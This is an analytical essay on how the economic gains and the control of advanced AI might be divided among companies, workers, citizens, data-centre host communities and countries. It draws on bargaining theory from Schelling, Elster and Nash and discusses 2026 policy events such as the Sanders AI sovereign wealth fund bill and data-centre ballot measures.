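# Dividing the gains and the control of advanced AI: can the dispute be settled by reasoned agreement?

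## What is being divided, and when a division is zero-sum

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems able to do a large part of the work that people now do for pay, may produce very large economic gains and give great power to the people who direct it. Companies, workers, citizens and states make rival claims to both, and no division can fully satisfy all of them. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have long studied such disputes. They disagree on whether reasons that every party accepts can settle one, or whether bargaining, voting or force always decides the outcome.

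### Gains and control

The gains take several forms, and different people receive them. Suppose that a company uses AI to do for 60 million dollars what used to cost it 100 million. The 40 million saved may stay in the company as profit for its shareholders. Some of it may go to employees as higher wages, and some to the government as tax. If competitors can make the same saving, they will cut their prices to win business, and much of the 40 million will go to customers as cheaper goods. Access to the systems is also a gain, since a hospital or a country that can use a powerful system may be able to do things that others cannot. A dispute over who gets how much of these gains, as distinct from whether to produce them, is called a distributive conflict.

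Control is the power to decide what companies build, for whom and within what limits. Shareholders hold some of it through their votes, directors through their board seats, and governments through regulation. The people who have control are often not the people who receive the gains. A citizen who gets a yearly payment from a public fund that owns AI shares may have no say in what the companies do. A regulator may be able to block a new system but earn nothing whether or not it is released. Offering one therefore does not satisfy a claim to the other. If a union asks for a say over which jobs a company automates, a larger bonus does not meet that request. Control and gains also affect each other over time, because the people who direct a company this year help decide how it shares out next year's profit.

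Making AI systems obedient would not end either dispute. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, in which AI agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Alignment, which means making an AI system act as the people behind it intend, does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. If two companies each sent a perfectly loyal AI agent to negotiate a contract with the other, the agents would still seek different prices.

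### When one side's gain is the other's loss

A situation is zero-sum if any gain to one party means an equal total loss to the others. Suppose A and B divide a fixed pot of 100 units into shares *a* and *b*, so that *a* + *b* = 100 however they divide it. If they move from 50 each to 60 for A and 40 for B, A gains the ten units that B loses. No change in the division can make both better off.

A situation is non-zero-sum if some outcomes are better for everyone than others. For example, A and B can produce 300 units through a joint project if they agree on how to share them. If they do not agree, each gets 50 from working alone, and these payoffs are called the disagreement point. The surplus is the amount that agreement adds to their combined total, which is 300 − (50 + 50) = 200. Both do better with an agreement if A's share is more than 50 but less than 250 and B gets the rest.

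| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal split | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Split that favours A | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Split that favours B | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Both parties prefer any of the three splits to no agreement, but they disagree about which of any two splits is better. The splits lie on the line *a* + *b* = 300, which is the Pareto frontier of the example, the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. Along that line, every unit A gains is a unit B loses, as in the fixed pot. The choice among the splits is therefore zero-sum, even though the choice between agreement and no agreement is not. Raising the project's yield from 300 to 3,000 would move the line outward, but the parties' interests would conflict just as completely along the new line.

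Being on the Pareto frontier is also a weak reason to favor a split. A split of 280 for A and 20 for B is on the frontier, although B would do better to walk away.

The standard treatment of this combination is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. It treats pure conflict as a special case, which in war would arise only in a war of complete extermination. Schelling represents each outcome of a two-person situation as a point, with one party's result on each axis. The points all lie on a downward-sloping line in pure conflict and on an upward-sloping line in pure common interest, where the parties rank every outcome alike. He calls a game "mixed-motive" if a line through at least one pair of its points slopes upward and a line through at least one other pair slopes downward. The 300-unit project is mixed-motive because moving from no agreement to the equal split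 raises both parties' results by 100, while moving from the equal split to 240 and 60 raises A's by 90 and lowers B's by 90.

Schelling imagines Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, out of contact, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win by choosing the same station, whichever it is, they only need to coordinate. In a third version, both win by choosing the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Schelling takes this third version as the model of bargaining, and most disputes over the proceeds of joint work resemble it.

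Even the fixed pot of 100 is zero-sum only if neither player can threaten damage to make the other yield. Schelling points out that such a threat adds a possible outcome, the damage itself, that is worse for both, so the game is no longer one of pure conflict. Dividing a pot that a long enough dispute would destroy is therefore not zero-sum, even if the amount looks fixed. A company's profit for last year is close to a fixed pot, but a strike, a lawsuit or the departure of its engineers could shrink its profit for the coming year.

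In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defence minister. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could coexist but had thought them separable, and he told Schelling that the book had changed his mind. People who propose to create the wealth first and argue about its division afterwards also assume that the two are separable. That order works only if neither the argument nor the expectation of it stops anyone from helping to create the wealth.

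### How a dispute over shares destroys the surplus

Two sensible parties can lose 200 units that both want because, as Schelling explains, there is a range of splits that both would accept. If A insists on 180, B can correctly reply that A would take 170 rather than 50. But B would also accept less than 130, and A knows it. At every point in the range, at least one party would accept less if it had to. Mathematicians have proposed formal rules that pick out a single point, but the parties' own interests don't oblige them to settle there.

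The power to bind oneself often decides the outcome. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He really would refuse to pay more, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. In the joint project, if A can bind itself to accept nothing under 240, B gets 60 by agreeing and 50 by refusing, so it will agree.

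B can make the same move. Schelling imagines buyers and sellers who bargain by mail, where a signed offer binds the sender before the other side has read it. If two incompatible offers cross in the mail, there is no sale. If A and B each bind themselves to 200 units, they claim 400 from a project that yields 300, so there is no deal and each gets 50. Each commitment was reasonable, because it would have worked if the other side had still been free to give way. A single commitment can also prevent a deal if it demands too much. If A binds itself to 260, B would get only 40 from the project and does better alone.

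In wage negotiations, for example, a union that wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60 may persuade its members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. Its leaders then cannot accept $1.60 without risking their positions, and the company faces a strike that the union can no longer call off. Schelling admits that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators use this tactic deliberately or stumble into it. He adds that a strike may succeed without ever taking place, because the union benefits from what the employer will concede to avoid it.

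### Four ways to settle a division

People can settle a division by reasoned agreement, bargain, vote or imposition. In a reasoned agreement, the parties accept the reasons for the terms as fair and do not merely give in to threats, fatigue or a majority. In a bargain, each party accepts because the terms are better for it than what it would get without a deal, whether or not it thinks they are fair. A vote binds the minority to terms it opposed. Under imposition, one party sets the terms and the others have no effective power to refuse.

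The political theorist Jon Elster drew the contrast between arguing and bargaining from the records of assemblies that wrote constitutions, which are agreements about who will hold power. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* quotes him as applying "criteria of validity" to arguments and "criteria of credibility" to threats and promises. In the joint project, if A says that it did two thirds of the work and should therefore have 200, B has to consider whether A did the work and whether work is the right measure. If A says that it will leave unless it gets 200, B has only to consider whether A would really settle for 50. A credible threat can still be unfair, and a party with no power to threaten anyone can have the better argument.

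Wanting a larger share is not an argument for getting one. Eriksen (2009) asks in *Explicating social action* why my desire for a larger piece of the cake would move others to give up theirs. Someone who has only the desire must bargain, and the result will depend on what each side can do if the talks fail. Elster's 1995 lecture *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* lists bargaining resources that come from outside the assembly, including armies, foreign powers, command over crowds and the ability to hold out. These resources change the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. If B can cut what A would get without a deal from 50 to 10, A will accept any share above 10, and a bargain on those terms begins to look like imposition.

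Before a vote, someone must choose the voting rule, and that choice already divides control. When the French estates met in 1789, the nobility and the clergy wanted one vote for each estate, which would have let them outvote the commoners of the Third Estate two to one. The Third Estate wanted one vote for each delegate, and prevailed. Elster also notes that majority voting can cycle through the same options. Suppose three people divide 300 units by majority vote, starting with 200 for the first, 100 for the second and 0 for the third. The second and third prefer a division of 0, 200 and 100. The first and third prefer 100, 0 and 200 to that, and the first and second then prefer the original division. Without a further rule, they could repeat these votes forever.

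Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) found in their case studies of international negotiations that arguing and bargaining rarely occur separately. Interested parties have good reason to mix them. For example, large political parties defend majority voting as a source of stable government, while small ones defend proportional voting as more democratic, and each system favours its defenders. Elster nevertheless rejects the conclusion that every appeal to fairness is self-interest in disguise, since nobody would gain by making such appeals if they never influenced anyone.

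Elster describes a case in which a political movement seems to have given up control it could have kept. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement, Civil Forum, wrote the rules for the first elections. A majority system would have let it sweep them, but it chose proportional voting so that all political tendencies, including the Communists, would have seats. Part of Elster's evidence is the word of one of Havel's own collaborators.

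Whether the debate is public also matters. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, and Elster finds excellent argument and very hard bargaining in its records. The French assembly of 1789 met in public, where its members spoke only of the public interest and many voted against their convictions out of fear. An outsider who hears only the language of fairness therefore cannot tell whether the parties are reaching a reasoned agreement or a bargain. Eriksen objects that Elster treats self-interest as the default explanation, although bargaining is as hard to identify as arguing. A party's behaviour when its disagreement point improves is better evidence than its speeches, because a party that accepted the terms only as a bargain then has more reason to reopen them than one that thought them fair.

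Argument can be useful even if it does not produce agreement. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* holds that good discussion sometimes clarifies a conflict of interests, so that the parties then negotiate or vote with a better understanding of what they want.

There are four competing positions on how far reasoned argument can settle the division of the gains and the control of advanced AI. The first is that reason can determine fair shares. The second is that people will always disagree about fairness, even when they are informed and argue in good faith. The third is that abundance will make the division matter less. The fourth is that the real contest is over control, a positional good whose value depends on having more of it than others.

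## Who claims a share of AI's gains and control, and on what grounds

Six groups claim a share of the gains from AI or of the control over it: AI companies and their investors, workers, citizens, people whose writing trained the models, communities that host data centres, and countries with no leading AI company. Many people belong to several of these groups, and their interests can conflict. A nurse in Ohio may own AI shares through her pension, worry about her job, have ten years of posts in the training data and live a mile from a data centre. A rule that increases the value of her pension may also increase her electricity bill.

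### Six claims and the principles behind them

Developers and investors base their claim on ownership. They paid for the research and the computers, and would have lost their money if the systems had failed. The stock market listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an idea of what this claim is worth. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other founders together own about 10% of the company. At the offer price of $83 a share, their stake was worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

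Anyone with savings can acquire the same kind of claim. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. But people get shares in proportion to what they can afford to buy, and those without savings get nothing.

Developers also claim control, partly on other grounds. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promises to take as long as necessary to make sure systems are safe before releasing them, and says the company will "not bend to either business or political pressure". This claim seems to rest on the belief that the people who build a system are the best judges of when it is safe. It cannot rest on ownership, because the business pressure he rejects comes largely from shareholders.

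Workers claim a share of AI's gains on two grounds, contribution and insurance. Employees of a profitable company can ask for a share of what they helped to earn, whether or not anyone loses a job. Workers at Korean chip makers did this in winning their profit-sharing deals. People who may lose their jobs to AI can ask for insurance against that loss. Amodei accepts a version of the insurance claim. In an essay quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support. He suggests paying for it through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

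Citizens can claim a share on the ground of equal citizenship, whatever they have done or lost. OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. As taxpayers, citizens also have an interest in not paying for the industry's failures. Progressive members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies on October 29, 2026, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

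People whose writing trained the models claim a share on the grounds that their work helped make them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told reporters that every tweet, email and article people send out is part of AI, according to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. Some of these writers also complain that they never consented. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York objects to companies using people's data without permission, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. A payment might satisfy the claim based on contribution, but resolving the complaint about consent would require a right to refuse.

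Countries with no leading AI company can claim a share on grounds of need, and also of contribution, because their people wrote part of the training data. Rich countries can also invest in the companies. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Poor countries have to rely on these arguments, or on a promise to share from richer states, which might later break it.

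The same money would be divided differently under each of these principles. Suppose a fund has $90 to share among three people. The first wrote a lot of training text and has a secure job. The second wrote nothing and lost her job to AI. The third wrote nothing and lost nothing. Under contribution, the first person would get all $90. Under insurance, the second would get it all, and under equal citizenship, each would get $30. The three could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how to divide the money.

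### What host communities voted for

Communities that host data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI systems, want compensation for local costs and a say over what companies build. On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a count for the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 measures that would have favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments more closely.

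Supporters of data centres point to jobs, investment and property tax. Residents worry about water, electricity, noise and land, according to Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, where 21 of the data centre measures were on the ballot, people told WVXU that they were already struggling with their bills and feared that electricity would cost even more (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). The same article cites a study by the research foundation of the state's Chamber of Commerce, which counts $40 billion of past and planned investment through 2030, and reports business groups' claim that communities with restrictions will lose out.

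Most of the measures that passed gave residents control but no money. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta. A measure in Perry, Ohio, comes closer to compensation by requiring developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

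The new limits on data centres left owners with much of what they already had. State law often protects projects that have approval, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which advises developers and investors. It adds that existing data centres may command higher rents because the limits will reduce competition. A town's vote against a new data centre may therefore enrich the owners of existing ones.

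The 41 votes took place only where someone had put the question on the ballot, so they do not measure national opinion. But wider polls gave similar results. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Polls before the election had suggested that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

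OpenAI was preparing a concession before the votes. *Szép csendben az OpenAI már készül az amerikai politikai fordulatra* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the company's policy team had worked since August on proposals that included state laws to give local people a real say over data centres. The company expected a Democratic House and timed the proposals for the weeks after the election. The timing fits a bargain better than persuasion, since OpenAI had reason to expect stricter limits after the election, but the residents' arguments may still have persuaded it.

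### The Sanders bill

The largest claim on behalf of the public is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' equity, paid in stock. The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Existing companies would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and new ones once they grew large enough. A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business, so the public would own half of only that part.

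*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. The government could also spend the money on health care, education and housing, but that would leave less for direct payments.

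The source of the $350 billion is less clear. The fund could not sell its stock. According to Roll Call, Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not currently profitable. A fund that owned half of the companies would receive half of their dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their combined value of $14 trillion. Companies that lose money, or that spend all they earn on new computers, could not pay nearly that much soon. The $1,000 therefore depends on future profits and on the companies deciding to distribute them.

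The bill's other purpose is control. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions it thought would harm the public. The President would nominate the seven commissioners from a list Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Besides the chair and vice chair, there would be one representative each for labour, privacy and public safety, one expert in AI safety, and one member who knew how to manage a large fund. The law would direct the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

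With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. This fits Sanders's stated aim of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". Some founders hold special shares with extra votes, and the bill seems designed to account for this by taking stock in exact proportion to the equity outstanding. Shareholders elect directors and vote on major changes such as mergers, but they do not normally vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would usually have to work through the directors to stop a release. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) describes the plan as Sanders first presented it in early June, which included a government seat with voting power on company boards. That would have been a more direct route.

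Sanders gives separate reasons for the two halves of the bill. He bases the claim to the money on humanity's contribution to AI. According to Thomson Reuters, he told the Senate on June 1 that "since AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", the wealth must benefit humanity. On control, he argues that the people who will live with the results should make the decisions, and that fewer than a dozen owners now make them.

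The argument from contribution doesn't quite support the payments in the bill. If writing earns a share, a novelist with twenty books in the training data should get more than someone who has written a few emails, and a writer in Kenya should get more than an American who has written nothing. The bill would pay only Americans. A supporter can answer that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so an equal payment is the fairest substitute. But that answer draws on the idea of equal citizenship, and it doesn't explain why people in other countries should get nothing.

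### Proposals that share money but little control

President Donald Trump also supports a public stake. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in the industry, and that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes. Later that month Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that he was exploring government investments in the companies. Being a partner could mean having a vote or only receiving money, and which of these the public would get is the question that matters most to Sanders.

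OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its stock (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American. If the government paid out 5% of that value every year, each person would receive about $9 a year. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave up 5% of its stock, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person, a tenth of what Sanders proposes.

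Musk prefers cash payments, and has written that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" is the best response to unemployment caused by AI. The summary of the Sanders bill quotes him as a supporter of the general idea, alongside OpenAI's public wealth fund and Anthropic's proposal for national funds with stakes in AI. But federal cheques would not change who owns the companies' shares or holds the votes. The apparent agreement covers only the public receiving money, not who should decide what companies build.

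| Proposal | Money for the public | Control for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of the stock, with a yearly payout of 5% of its value | Half of the votes, through a commission |
| OpenAI's reported 5% stake | About $62.5 billion in stock at the November valuation | Little, unless the stock carried special rights |
| Income support, as Amodei describes it | Payments from taxes on companies or capital gains | None inside the companies |
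| Federal cheques, as Musk prefers | Cash, in an amount he has not tied to company profits | None inside the companies |
| Grove City's ballot measure | No direct payment | Voter approval of large developments |

Sanders said he wanted to go further than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because the public needs the power to refuse as well as a payment. But someone who wants only a yearly income might prefer taxes on profits to a commission that can block profitable products.

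### The critics' case

Sanders compares his fund to those of Norway and Alaska, which share out wealth from oil. In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), the blogger Cameron replies that AI companies are very different from the industries behind such funds, partly because oil stays in the ground until someone extracts it, while engineers and investors can go elsewhere. Cameron adds that a state that owns an oil field can charge for the oil, but nobody owned the collective knowledge of humanity before companies trained models on it.

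The usual argument for a one-time surprise tax on existing stock is that it cannot undo past investment. But the Sanders tax would also apply to every future company that reached $200 million in AI receipts, so investors would allow for it in advance. A founder who owned 40% of a start-up would know from the beginning that reaching the threshold would reduce that stake to 20%. Some investors might put less money into new companies, and some companies might try to stay below the threshold. The bill has rules against companies that move abroad to avoid the tax but are still run from the United States or keep most of the same shareholders. Those rules might not cover a founder who started abroad.

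The risk to taxpayers is harder to assess. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses in their value and the federal government would not. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the stock, but the fund would own half of the companies and would take half of any fall. If the fund's value fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the yearly payout would drop from $350 billion to $175 billion. Families would lose $500 a person, and if Congress had come to rely on the money for housing or health care, it would have to cut spending or raise taxes.

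The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and would have more reason to do so if millions of voters received payments from its profits. The companies may value that possibility. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. If he is right, companies that offer the government stock are doing so partly in exchange for protection, and the public should ask what it is giving in return.

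A government that owns part of a company and also regulates it has a conflict of interest. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a new model, and the delay would reduce the value of a $2 trillion company by 10%. A fund that owned half of the company would lose $100 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by $5 billion. The commission under the Sanders bill would face this conflict because its duties include both public safety and financial solvency. A passive stake of 5% would create a smaller conflict, but it would still give the government a reason to go easy on the company, and it would come with no vote.

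Taxes already give governments an interest in company profits, so public ownership would strengthen an existing conflict of interest. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends", the benefits beyond the payments. Those benefits would depend heavily on who sits on the commission. The President nominates its members, so a president who favoured rapid development could choose the most permissive names on the list. In practice, the bill would transfer control from the founders to whoever wins presidential and Senate elections.

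### After the midterms and the listing

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The Sanders bill had looked unlikely to pass under Republican control, and it will lapse when the old Congress ends in January. Sanders told NPR he would introduce several AI bills in the new Congress, and that he also wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Heffernan (2026), in the investor note *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*, gave the Democrats 254 House seats and 54 Senate seats on November 8, based on calls by news organisations. They would fall short of two thirds even if they won every undecided race.

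Trump's support for a public stake leaves some room for a deal, and Sanders thinks Trump can be persuaded on AI safety. But Trump has repeatedly said that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China, as McQue reported, so he is more likely to accept a fund that pays people than a commission that can stop a product. The easiest deal would probably be to share some of the money and leave control with the companies, but that control is what Sanders objects to most in the present arrangement.

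The companies also have resources that do not depend on argument. The two largest networks of political committees funded by the AI industry spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, as reported by HR NEWS. They then largely withdrew from the general election as the public's dislike of data centres became clear. Supporters of stricter rules also have wealthy donors, but Sanders said that the industry's ability to spend against its opponents makes it harder to talk with AI executives. In the terms Elster used for constitutional assemblies, election money is a bargaining resource that comes from outside the discussion.

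Since Anthropic's listing, many more investors have a claim based on ownership, and that claim has a public price. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a 50% tax would take about $750 billion of stock. Part of that would now come from individuals who bought at $83, and part from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which bought $26 billion of stock in a separate private sale. A supporter of the bill must explain why a teacher who invested her savings in November should give up half her shares. Sanders might answer that she would also receive the public payment, but she would gain overall only if her holding was small.

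The first day of trading also showed how unsteady a public payment based on stock would be. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed just above $97. A fund that owned half of the company would have lost about $130 billion between the open and the close. OpenAI has delayed its listing. In November it was seeking $15 billion to $20 billion from private investors, after first aiming for at least $30 billion at a higher valuation, according to Nairametrics. As of late November 2026, the public fund was still a proposal, and private ownership of the companies was continuing to spread.

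### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether AI will destroy jobs faster than it creates them and whether the gains will spread without government action. Others are about values, such as whether people who contributed to the training data deserve a share of the stock. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much of the disagreement is of each kind. They used language models to extract arguments about the risks of AI from interviews in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and to find the points on which optimists and pessimists contradict each other.

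In the debate about jobs, the researchers compared 2,358 pairs of arguments from different speakers and found a direct contradiction in 869 of them. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 47.8% of these were about forecasts, 37.8% about causes, 7.5% about current facts and only 6.7% about values. Optimists typically argued that past technologies had moved people into better work and created new jobs. Pessimists replied that AI can do the thinking itself, so the pattern may not repeat, or that the owners will keep the gains.

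One of the comparisons resembles the dispute over a public fund. In separate interviews, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. They differed on two questions of cause: whether the gains will spread widely, and whether the labour market will recover without deliberate policy. They also differed on two questions of value: whether the change is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action to help the people it harms. Complete employment statistics might settle the questions of cause, but Dalio could accept all of Altman's forecasts about average incomes and still think that the people harmed deserve a plan to help them.

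The low figure for values should be read with some caution. In the whole collection, 42.5% of the value premises were implicit, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction. The larger problem is that podcast guests who discuss the future of employment are mostly experts and executives, and they were debating what will happen to jobs. A union negotiator and a shareholder arguing over who should own the companies might disagree about values far more often.

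This distinction separates proposals in the American dispute that look alike. The income support that Amodei describes depends on a forecast, because he recommends it only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. If employment stays high for ten years, his case for it disappears. Musk's cheques are also a response to unemployment. Sanders's claim that people should share in wealth built on their writing does not depend on the level of employment.

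How much a public stake is worth depends on a causal question, whether the gains from AI will spread. If competition forces AI companies to cut their prices, most of the gains will go to customers, profits will be low, and the fund will pay little. If a few companies keep the gains, their stock will be valuable and the fund will pay a lot. Public ownership of half the stock therefore works as a kind of insurance against concentrated gains. Two people who disagree about whether the gains will spread could both accept it for that reason, provided they agreed on what to do about control.

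Evidence would do less to settle the dispute over control. Experience might show whether a public commission blocks harmful products or only delays useful ones, and that would change some people's minds. But some supporters of the Sanders bill believe that people are entitled to a say in decisions that will transform their lives, even if experts would decide better. Some shareholders believe that a company's owners are entitled to run it within the law. Better employment forecasts would not change either group's view.

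## The case that reason can fix fair shares

Philosophers and economists have argued in two main ways that reason can fix fair shares. Some ask what rational people would agree to if each wanted as much as possible. Others ask what people would choose if they did not know which share would be theirs. Neither method requires the parties to agree first on whether contribution, need or equal citizenship should determine the shares, so either might settle a dispute in which each side appeals to a different principle.

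### Nash's rule

The standard theory of rational bargaining comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. He imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He represented those preferences by utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the person likes more. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by probability. For example, someone who is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 units or nothing values 25 units half as much as 100.

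Nash set four conditions for a fair bargain:

- The bargain is on the Pareto frontier, because two rational people would not pass up a gain for both.
- If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- The result does not depend on the scale of either party's utility, because the scale is as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- If other options disappear but the agreed bargain is still possible, the parties keep it.

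He proved that only one rule meets all four, which is that the parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If a deal gives them utilities *u* and *v*, and failing to agree gives them *c* and *d*, that product is (*u* − *c*) × (*v* − *d*).

A short proof starts by scaling the parties' gains so that both get 0 without a deal and 1 at the outcome with the highest product. No possible outcome can then give them a total above 2, because a gamble with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. If we add imaginary options, without exceeding that total, until the two positions are interchangeable, the parties must gain equally and waste nothing, which puts them at (1, 1). That outcome is still possible when we remove the imaginary options, so they keep it.

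If both parties value money at a constant rate and can pay each other, Nash's rule gives them equal profits. Without money, the gains can look uneven. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The two scales have no common unit, so these numbers do not show that Bill gained more.

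### Why the more cautious party gets less

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values *x* units at *x*. B values the remaining 100 − *x* units at √(100 − *x*), so each further unit adds less to B's utility than the one before. B is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. B would accept 25 units for certain instead of a coin toss for all 100, while A would want 50.

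Nash's rule maximises *x* × √(100 − *x*), where *x* is A's share. The product is largest when *x* = 2(100 − *x*), so A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3. In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) works through the same case, framed as a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

B gets less because it has more to fear from a breakdown. If they are about to settle on 50 units each and A asks for one more, giving up that unit would lower B's utility by about 1%, so B will give way if it thinks refusing carries more than a 1% risk of losing the whole deal. The same unit would raise A's utility by 2%, so A will keep asking even if the risk is nearly 2%. A stops asking for more when it has 66.7 units, because one more unit would then add 1.5% to its utility and take 1.5% from B's.

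This explains the result but doesn't show that it is fair. People are often cautious because they have little. A worker with rent to pay has more to fear from a failed negotiation than a company with a billion dollars in the bank, so Nash's rule would give the worker less.

An arbitrator applying the rule would also have to find out how each party feels about risk, and B would have a reason to lie, because it would get 50 units if it pretended to be indifferent to risk. Kıbrıs reports that when both parties can misstate their attitudes under Nash's rule, each does best to appear as tolerant of risk as possible, and they end up dividing a single good equally.

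### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They kept Nash's other conditions but rejected the one that says removing options the parties did not choose should not change the agreement. Suppose that A and B both value every unit equally and agree to split 100 units equally. A new law then bars A from taking more than 80. Under Nash's condition they keep the equal split, since it is still legal. But B could argue that A's best possible result has fallen while B's has not, and that the shares should reflect this. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give A 44.4 units and B 55.6, so that each gets 55.6% of its maximum.

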